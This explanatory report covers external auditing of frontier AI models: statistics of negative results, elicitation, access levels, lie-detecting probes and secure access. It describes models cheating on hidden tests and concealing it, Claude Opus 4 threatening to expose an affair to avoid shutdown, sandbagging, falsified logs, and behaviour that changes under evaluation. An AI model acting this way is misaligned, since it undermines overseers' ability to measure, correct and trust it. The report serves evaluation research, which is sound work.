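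OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the risk categories it tracks to three and dropped persuasion. The company said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion wasn't even among the categories OpenAI would continue to research under the framework, although OpenAI had said when explaining the change that it would keep studying how persuasive its models are. The old measurements of persuasion were weak, which was a reason to improve them. OpenAI's rules may well catch some propagandists, but under the 2025 framework no level of persuasive ability obliges the company to delay a release.

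Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, a risk that the European Union's Code of Practice also names. Under the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably cause severe harm. The company must then make a safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public.

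The framework calls this threshold exploratory and doesn't say how large a change counts as substantial. It also lacks the lower warning level that the April update introduced for some other risks. An auditor would have to ask which contexts the company has identified and what test result would raise an alarm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The framework also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, so the threshold doesn't directly address Bengio and colleagues' worry that a model might manipulate people for its own ends.

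Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) took effect on 12 November. It puts the company's rules against fake accounts, fabricated news sites and hidden authorship into one section, which covers both commercial and political deception. The policy also prohibits planting misleading material in the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers. These rules apply to customers and do not limit how persuasive a model may be.

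The same update removed a blanket ban on personalised voter targeting. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* explains that campaigns may now use Claude for legitimate work, such as preparing voter information in different languages, but deceptive targeting and misuse of personal data remain forbidden. The new rule is harder to audit because finding personalised targeting is no longer enough to show a violation. The auditor must also check whether the messages are true, who is really sending them and where the personal data came from.

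## When does a test that finds nothing count as evidence?

If a model breaks into a server once, without help or cheating, it has that ability. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the tester may have given it a poor scaffold, stopped it too early or set an impossible task. Developers still rely on failures as evidence, because their safety policies generally let them release a model that hasn't reached a dangerous level of ability.

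How much an auditor learns from a test that finds nothing depends on how likely the test was to find the ability if the model had it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can do something dangerous, and the test never gives a false alarm. If the test would find the ability nine times out of ten, a negative result lowers that chance to about 4%. If the test would find it only one time in five, the chance falls only to about 26%.

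Getting a model to do something once can show that it is capable of the behavior, but not that it tends to behave that way. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails. The emails showed that he planned to shut the chatbot down and was having an affair, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said the team had removed the model's other options one by one until the harmful one looked best. The AI Security Institute complained that many studies of scheming lack hypotheses and control conditions, though it acknowledged some are well designed.

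### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose a model attempts a task 30 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)^30. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the auditor can rule out only success rates above about 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives roughly the same limit.

| Runs without a success | Highest true rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Successes to expect in 5,000 attempts at that rate |
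| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 475 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |

The last column matters because a widely used model may make thousands of attempts, and a thief can run a stolen copy as often as they can afford. If a model's true success rate is one in a thousand, a test of 30 runs will find nothing 97% of the time, yet the model is more than 99% likely to succeed at least once in 5,000 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is no more than 5%, an auditor would need about 292,000 runs without a success. Nobody will run a task that takes hours that many times, so repetition alone can't rule out rare successes.

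OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If an attempt costs $10 and one in a thousand works, a success costs $10,000 on average. A criminal group might pay that for a valuable enough target if the failed attempts went undetected.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task often aren't. METR runs each of its tasks six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Suppose an auditor records 30 failures by running five tasks six times each, and the model's result on a given task never varies. The auditor then has only five independent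 results, and the model might still be able to do up to 45% of similar tasks. The auditor would learn more from adding new tasks than from repeating the old ones.

### Did the tester get the best out of the model?

An auditor can run a test thousands of times and still be misled if the model has the wrong tools or too little time. In one of the AI Security Institute's tests on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do. Performance also depends on the scaffold. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's network exercises when the scaffold condensed earlier work so that the model kept the important details during a long run.

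Strong elicitation is appropriate for testing whether a model can do something at all. To compare two models, an evaluator should instead give both the same scaffold and budget, although a shared scaffold may suit one model badly. OpenAI cites METR's measurements as a good example of a standardised comparison. METR adjusts its set-up for each model on a small group of practice tasks, but a low score in a standardised comparison is still weaker evidence that a model cannot do a task than failure with a scaffold built for that model.

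Even a model that never refuses will fail a task that is impossible because a file is missing or the scoring is wrong. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. If a person finishes the task, the auditor knows it is possible and roughly how hard it is. The time professionals take probably overstates the difficulty for someone who already knows the project, and for some tasks METR has only an expert's estimate of the time.

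### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a result can be hard to interpret even with good access. METR could query the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and a version that showed its raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for the scaffold of Codex, its programming agent, and updated its answers to questions METR had asked for its Frontier Risk Report.

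METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the model succeeds half the time. But METR detected cheating in more of the model's runs than for any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the problem. The estimate depended on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

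| How METR scored runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three treatments are unsatisfactory, so METR did not consider any of the results a robust measurement. Scoring a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody observed. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it may not have been able to do. Excluding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval stretched to more than five years of full-time work. The highest figure was also far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure.

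METR still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies less on METR's own test than a reader might expect from an independent evaluation.

A reassuring report is weaker evidence if the developer could have blocked an alarming one. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

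METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and that OpenAI noticed and shared the incidents. It took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more serious tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't determine whether they have, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

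Cheating doesn't always make a result this uncertain. OpenAI reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when human reviewers removed the successes the model had gained by cheating.

METR also had too few long tasks for the strongest models. By May 2026 it was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If two models complete nearly every task, the evaluator may find no difference between them even though one is much more capable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs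 useful. This is also a negative result, and better elicitation might change it.

### When a model hides what it can do

If a model is sandbagging, extra attempts may not reveal anything. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. The AI Security Institute ran the experiment with researchers from Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI.

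A red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to sandbag by doing worse on certain tests unless the input contained a hidden trigger, which let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three were not trained to sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the investigators. The investigators, a blue team of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' activations. In a later phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

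The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it was confident that only one of the five should be deployed, and that model was a sandbagger. It suspected all three innocent models. One of them was a copy of the weak model that the team was using for comparison, padded to look larger. Its ordinary mistakes seemed suspicious because the team expected more from a model of its apparent size.

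Fine-tuning helped the most. The blue team trained a model on a single correct example of a task and measured how much its score rose, which exposed one of the sandbaggers. The team ran out of time to try this on the task where the other sandbagger underperformed, but the researchers later found that it would have raised that model's score by 35 percentage points. Training the models to stop refusing recovered none of the hidden performance, so an auditor can't assume that a model without refusals is doing its best. Detectors that looked for deception in the activations gave the right signal for one sandbagger, but some of the planted habits also set them off, and the team didn't trust them.

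Training on one example is an imperfect way to detect sandbagging because it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, in one case by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. But an auditor who only wants to know what a model can do can use the higher score whether or not the model was sandbagging. The auditor does have to check that the example hasn't given away the answer. In noughts and crosses, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves it had just seen.

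Taylor and colleagues tested only ten models, including five from an easier practice round, with a single blue team. Their detection rates therefore don't show how often auditors would miss sandbagging in general. The red team also trained its models directly to underperform. If a model instead came to underperform through its own reasoning, its chain of thought might reveal this, or the fine-tuning that worked here might not work on it.

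Apollo Research tested a commercial model, GPT-5.5, for sandbagging in a situation where the model understood that a high score might lead its developers to remove the ability being tested or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still scored between 99.6% and 100%. In 52% of the runs, however, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% in a control version. Apollo found little behavioural evidence of sandbagging, but it is unclear whether the model would have scored as highly if it hadn't suspected a test.

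### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can grow during training even when nobody trains for it. In March 2026 OpenAI, which studies the problem with Apollo, reported on a stage of o3's training meant to improve the model's abilities. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, but on both kinds of test the model reasoned more about how someone might score or monitor it.

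In one alignment test, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of that stage and release, reasoning about the test fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model now behaved well for the right reasons or had just stopped writing down its thoughts about the test. An auditor who saw only the released model might take the 0.7% as good news and would have no reason to ask which explanation was correct.

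The chain of thought gives only a lower bound on awareness, because a model may recognise a test without saying so there. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured recognition directly by showing 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asking which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest. These scores measure how well models recognise a test when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted or change their behaviour.

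Knowing they are being tested doesn't always make models behave better. In an OpenAI study, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives a possible explanation. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, but what they thought the test was measuring seems to have mattered more. They respected the warnings 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly, compared with 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

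In a small experiment, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 behaved better when told that its behaviour was being measured, which is the effect evaluators usually fear. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The paper describes the work as "very tentative". There is also evidence that the problem is smaller than it sounds, as *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that awareness a model expresses in words has limited effect on its behaviour.

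Because this evidence is so mixed, an auditor can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The auditor can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real use, though OpenAI warns that models may notice inconsistencies even in those. The raw chain of thought shows what the model took the test to be about, if the model writes this down. With white-box access, the auditor can also weaken the activations associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which the behaviour changed.

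### What should a negative result include?

A reader learns almost nothing from the statement "We found no evidence that the model can break into servers." Suppose instead that the auditor reports that the model failed all 300 runs, six on each of 50 tasks that experienced professionals had completed within eight hours. The auditor used a version of the model that doesn't refuse and fine-tuned it on worked examples. The model's partial scores had stopped improving with a bigger budget, and its raw chain of thought gave no sign that it was holding back. These results would be stronger evidence that the model can't break into servers.

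This is much stronger evidence, and the reader can also see its limits. If a model's result on a given task never varies, a model that fails 50 tasks might still be able to do about 6% of similar ones. The report also gives little information about tasks that would take an expert several weeks.

OpenAI's playbook recommends reporting much of the same detail. Evaluators should state the claim they are testing, the exact system, the budget and the elicitation methods. They should also explain how they checked for cheating, refusals, sandbagging, faulty tasks and answers the model might have seen in training. OpenAI calls weak elicitation that could have been avoided "a measurement failure" and says it gives evaluators specific advice on getting the best from its models. It asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, and it shares reasoning traces where needed to assess deception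 or awareness.

However, the playbook doesn't discuss letting evaluators fine-tune the model, which was the most effective remedy in the auditing games. It sets no minimum time or number of attempts, and it leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment. Evaluators can follow its advice on reporting and still have weak evidence if the developer gives them too little time. NPR reported that SecureBio disclosed it had four days with Astra. That disclosure helps readers discount a negative result, but it can't replace the testing that wasn't done.

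## How much access does each kind of test need?

An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model favours men can mostly find out from the model's answers. An auditor who suspects a model of hiding an ability may have to retrain it, and one who wants to know whether the company followed its own safety policy may need almost no access to the model. Developers are reluctant to give deep access because it can expose trade secrets and weaken security, so it matters which tests require it.

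### What a developer can open

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a developer can offer into access to the model, information about it, and time.

Their black-box category includes checkpoints, the raw chain of thought, versions that don't refuse, and the option of switching filters off, because in each case the auditor still only sends and reads text. Grey-box access adds word probabilities, some activations, control over how the model picks its words, and fine-tuning on the auditor's own examples. With white-box access, the auditor can read and change all the activations and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. The auditor can also choose the loss function, the score that training tries to reduce, and so decide what further training teaches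 the model.

Researchers don't use these labels consistently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* counts fine-tuning as a white-box technique. It also describes "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model through the developer's systems but can't copy the weights. It says this allows all the same tests as full white-box access. An audit report should list what the auditor could do, since "grey-box access" may or may not include fine-tuning.

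Charnock and colleagues divide information into four kinds: training data, deployment, internal test results and safeguards. A developer can disclose a little or a lot of each. For training data, it might name only the topics it left out, estimate how much dangerous material got past its filters, or let the auditor search the data under supervision. Suppose a model fails a set of questions about viruses. If the developer removed nearly all the virology papers from the training data, the model probably doesn't know the answers. If the model trained on thousands of them, the auditor should suspect weak elicitation or sandbagging. For internal test results, a developer might answer only yes or no. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, which is much less useful than seeing the full reports and transcripts.

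Evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. More time takes up the developer's staff hours, may delay a release, and makes the released model more likely to differ from the one tested.

Charnock and colleagues wrote about tests of dangerous capabilities, so their taxonomy has no category for usage logs, records of decisions or interviews with staff, all of which an on-site audit may need. It also has no category for computing power, although an auditor needs a lot of it to fine-tune a large model or run an agent for days.

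### Three Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three Access Levels. The levels describe what the auditor receives, unlike the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Access to the model | Main information | Time | Suggested use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Queries to checkpoints and to versions that don't refuse; raw chain of thought; filters on or off | Topics left out of training; the model's standing instructions; a summary of internal results; details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or models that pose little risk |
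| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | Also tool settings and the methods behind internal tests | At least 20 business days | Releases with much greater abilities |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, custom loss functions and direct access to the filters | Also the make-up of the training data, the design of the scaffold, and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Leaps in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

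The levels draw on published research, discussions with experts and the European Union's Code of Practice. They are an attempt to make the Code's standards for "appropriate" access concrete. The paper does not test whether auditors with AL2 access find more than auditors with AL1. In January 2026, it called AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers.

The levels barely differ in time. The paper describes AL1 auditors as having too little time to design their own tests, yet it sets the same 20-day minimum for them as for AL2 auditors. The paper's suggested uses for each level are a bigger problem, because they depend on how much more capable the new model is, which is something the audit is meant to find out. If a model hid a new ability, its developer might class it as a minor update and give the auditor AL1 access, the level least likely to reveal the ability.

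### The case for going deeper

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* made an early and full case for deep access. A model has so many possible inputs that a black-box auditor has to guess which ones will cause trouble, and the result depends partly on how good those guesses are. A developer who knows the questions in advance can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor with access to gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, and keep making them until the model produces one. If this search fails, the auditor has better evidence that the model would also withstand an attacker who has only a chat window.

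The paper also records an opposing view from Google, which claimed while lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of verifying a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. The paper calls this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about performance, since counting a system's mistakes on a fixed test doesn't require source code. But such a test won't reveal a flaw that appears only on inputs nobody thought to include.

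An auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 offers a more direct comparison. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. This is good evidence that access can determine whether an audit succeeds, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. The same paper also cites a study in which deception detectors that used a model's internals only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

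The sandbagging game from the previous section shows more precisely which kind of access helps. In the practice round, where the red team made little effort to hide the sandbagging, reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly worked but missed one sandbagger. For the main game, the red team trained its sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model's answers, and black-box methods no longer detected them. Fine-tuning recovered the hidden performance, but Taylor and colleagues found that the training example had to come from the same task.

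An auditor with fine-tuning access also needs a correct solution to the task being tested. The blue team could use up to 16 examples written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. An auditor testing the world's most capable model has no stronger model to draw on, so human experts would have to write the examples. For some dangerous tasks, a correct example would itself be hazardous.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) bases its argument on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 partway through a test. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed the passages in which it suspected a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can't run this experiment.

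Reading the chain of thought may not be enough either. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, the model wrote about being tested at a rate of 0.8%, but tools that read its activations found unspoken signs of awareness at a rate of 6.5%. Apollo concludes that evaluators looking for deception and other routes to loss of control need at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools, and activations. Apollo also wants outsiders to be able to suppress a model's awareness of being tested if the developer can.

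Apollo Research is paid to run such tests, so it has an interest in better access. Still, the figures for o3 are strong evidence that editing the reasoning can change a result. The 6.5% figure is less certain because detectors of this kind can raise false alarms, as they did in the sandbagging game.

Apollo also proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This rule avoids having to settle in advance how deep an audit should go, and it keeps up as methods improve. However, if the company hasn't examined the model's internals, the rule doesn't give outsiders access to them either.

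### Varying access, data and computing power together

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor short of access, data or computing power can make up for it with more of another, whereas most of this debate considers only access. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to audit models whose true properties they already knew. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries it could use, and how many parameters it had (their measure of computing power). They ran each combination 64 times and drew lines through the combinations that performed equally well. If one line joins deep access and little data to shallow access and a lot of data, the auditor can substitute one for the other.

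In one task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. A model that approves 60% of men and 45% of women has a gap of 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, increasing the queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That is expected because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

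Another task was to catch a developer who tampers with the audit by returning the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor asked about. For example, a lender might replace an applicant its model rejects with a similar one the model approves. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers for this task and scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A probe given only the classifier's yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, and access to the last hidden layer (the last activations before the output) added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, plausibly because it is closest to the input and keeps traces of it. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

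Even with full access, these averages imply a score of only about 0.69, though they include probes trained on a single query per classifier. The researchers also made the cheating hard to spot by choosing a substitute about which the classifier was similarly confident. When they instead used the nearest input with the opposite answer, the raw score was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly. The access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on how well the developer hides the cheating.

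The last task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral-Small-3.1, Gemma-3, Llama-3.3 and Qwen-2.5. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer honestly or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions, and classified whether the reply was a lie. The table gives the largest probe's average scores across the four models.

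| What the probe saw | With 100 transcripts | With 3,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer, close to the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Almost all the benefit of access to the model's internals came from a single layer. A probe with 25 times as many parameters scored at most 0.035 higher, and logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, did about as well as the best probe in almost every case.

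### When can an auditor trade one resource for another?

On average, 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer scored slightly lower (0.90) than 100 transcripts with one (0.92), but the difference varied greatly between models. For Qwen, the probe with the hidden layer scored much higher, at 0.98 to 0.88. The two were level at 0.93 for Gemma, and the larger set of transcripts scored higher for Mistral, at 0.88 to 0.85. A regulator would insist on access to activations after studying only Qwen, but might accept more data instead after studying only Mistral.

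Goyal and colleagues conclude that a developer and an auditor may have room to negotiate. If the developer won't give access to the model's internals, it could offer more queries instead. But Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. An auditor who can only query the model will struggle to find one, even with the full training data.

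The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Charnock and colleagues accept that word probabilities can partly make up for a short audit, because they reduce the number of samples the auditor needs. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 30% of the time, an auditor who can only read its answers needs about 900 of them to estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points. An auditor who can see the probability the model assigns to each option can get the rate from one query. This doesn't work for a task that takes an agent several hours, because no single probability corresponds to success.

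More queries seem able to make up for limited access only when the outputs contain the missing information. A fairness gap is visible in the outputs, so more queries will reveal it. Yes-or-no answers contain nothing that would expose a careful model substitution, however many the auditor collects. A backdoor does show up in the outputs, but only for inputs the auditor is unlikely to try, so more queries could reveal it in theory but have no realistic chance of doing so.

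In tests of persuasion, data can substitute for deeper access to the model. With enough past conversations, an auditor could train a separate model to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies, as in the 2025 persuasion study, without access to the internals of the model being tested.

### When more access makes the audit worse

An auditor looking for lies won't know in advance what kind to expect. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested their probes on three kinds that were not in the training data: the model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, picked a wrong option on purpose, or misdescribed itself. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kinds used in training to 0.67 on the new ones.

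For deliberately wrong options, more access made the probes worse on two of the three models tested. On Llama, they scored 0.57 with access to word probabilities but 0.49, no better than guessing, with access to every layer. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 also lowered scores on new kinds of lie, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, whenever the probes had access to a hidden layer.

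The probes had probably learned to recognise something peculiar to the training examples, such as traces of the instruction to deceive, which was present when the model wrote those lies. A probe trained on data from more of the model, or on more examples of one kind of lie, can fit those peculiarities more closely. An auditor with excellent access could therefore report that a detector is 99% reliable by this measure even though it misses most lies of another kind.

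Part of this test resembles a test for sandbagging. The researchers used only replies in which a model said it didn't know the answer to a dangerous question, so the probe had to distinguish real ignorance from pretence. With full access, the probe scored between 0.62 and 0.69, which is better than guessing but far too weak to support a claim that a model isn't hiding what it knows.

### Do these results apply to frontier systems?

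The classifiers in the fairness and tampering tasks had five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters each. The largest probe had about 200,000 parameters, so it could be over 200 times the size of the classifier it examined. At a frontier company, the model would be far larger than any probe. The researchers could also train their probes on more than a thousand similar classifiers with known answers, whereas no auditor has a thousand frontier models to train on. The specific numbers therefore don't apply to frontier models, but the general pattern probably does, because the reasons for it don't depend on size.

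The language models are more realistic, but they lied mostly because someone had told them to, and their lies were one or two sentences long and about simple facts. A frontier agent that misleads its developers over several hours of work may leave very different traces.

The finding that computing power matters little is the easiest to misapply. Goyal and colleagues measured the size of the probe, but an auditor testing an agent needs computing power to run the agent, and with too little may miss some of what it can do. The study also tested access only up to activations. It did not cover fine-tuning, weights, training data, logs or the length of the audit, so it doesn't show whether those are worth demanding.

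### Matching the question to the access

The table below lists the access an auditor would need to answer each of eight questions. Entries marked "E" are based on an experiment that compared results with more and less access. Entries marked "J" are judgements based on how the test works.

| Question | Minimum access | Preferred access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the model replicate itself? | A version that doesn't refuse, its raw chain of thought, a good scaffold and isolated machines (J) | Also fine-tuning, the permissions of the company's own agents, decoy weights, and access and network logs (J) |
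| How persuasive is it? | A version without safeguards, control over its instructions, and thousands of participants (J) | Also fine-tuning, checkpoints from before and after each stage of training, and usage records (J) |
| Is it sandbagging? | Fine-tuning, with a correct example of the task (E) | Also activations, the raw chain of thought and training records (J) |
| Does it recognise tests? | Raw chain of thought (J) | Also activations, and the means to edit its reasoning (E) |
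| Is it lying? | One hidden layer and a set of known lies (E) | Also known lies of several other kinds, to check the detector (J) |
| Does it treat two groups differently? | Its answers to 100 or more queries, balanced between the groups (E) | More queries, before any deeper access (E) |
| Did the developer tamper with its answers? | Raw scores and at least one hidden layer (E) | Every layer, including the one nearest the input (E) |
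| Did the company follow its own safety rules? | Internal test results, incident reports, decision records and interviews with staff (J) | Also complete logs, a free choice of whom to interview, and unannounced checks (J) |

An "E" doesn't always mean strong evidence. The entry for sandbagging is based on a few models that a red team had trained to underperform, and the entries for tampering on tiny classifiers. Some judgements are safer because they don't depend on experiments. For example, an auditor clearly can't check who approved a release without seeing the record of the decision.

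For self-replication, the preferred access lets the auditor test the company's own defences around the weights as well as the model's skill.

Auditors testing persuasion are likely to run short of participants and time before they run short of access. An audit of twenty business days lasts about 28 calendar days, which is too short to measure how much of an effect remains after a month.

Checking whether a company followed its own rules can also require access to the model. If the rules allow a release only when tests indicate that the model lacks some dangerous ability, the auditor has to judge whether those tests could have detected that ability. This requires at least as much access as the tests do.

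## How can deep access be kept secure?

When an auditor has deep access, the developer's secrets, including the model's weights, may leak through the auditor, and a model whose safeguards are off for a test may break into computers outside the test. Developers usually cite the risk of leaks when they restrict access, but the incidents that they and their testers disclosed in the summer of 2026 were caused by models that acted outside their tests.

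### What could leak?

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank on defence and security, held three online workshops on secure access with AI developers, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists between October and December 2025. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents an "Access–Risk Matrix" for closed models based on these discussions. The project drew on 39 experts in all, and Google supported it.

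The rows of the matrix are kinds of access, and the columns are risks. Someone could steal the model, learn enough about its training to build a similar one, tamper with it, or get round its safeguards. Staff could expose secrets by accident, someone could steal an auditor's login details, or the access could stay open after the audit ends. The last column covers "weaponisation", which means using the model's abilities to do harm.

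A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without this kind of access. "Medium" means the access helps an attacker substantially, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly. Hurel and colleagues list safeguards by risk, so the last column of the table below lists their safeguards for the risks they rate high.

| Kind of access | Risks rated high | Safeguards against those risks |
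| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking questions and reading the answers | Getting round safeguards | Time-limited testing; agreements on how to disclose weaknesses |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft of the model; accidental exposure | Secure enclaves; systems that allow no exports; logged sessions; screened staff |
| Changing the model, including by fine-tuning | Tampering; getting round safeguards; weaponisation; access that outlasts the audit | Isolated fine-tuning; vetting; logins that expire automatically |
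| Settings, such as standing instructions | None | |
| Training data | Building a similar model; accidental exposure | Separate compartments; need-to-know approval; secure handling |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Secure handling; security training; a duty to report incidents |
| Tools and scaffold | Access that outlasts the audit | Logins that expire automatically; checks for dormant accounts |
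| Computing infrastructure | Stolen login details; access that outlasts the audit | Hardware security keys; minimal permissions; logins that expire automatically |

Every kind of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only ask the model questions could train another model to imitate its answers, which Hurel and colleagues rate a medium risk of theft. They consider the ability to change the model the riskiest kind of access, but auditors have reason to want it because fine-tuning was the best way to expose sandbagging in the auditing games.

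The list of safeguards doesn't cover tampering, but tampering is simple to prevent. The auditor can fine-tune a separate copy of the model on isolated machines, and the developer can delete that copy afterwards, so the model that customers use never changes.

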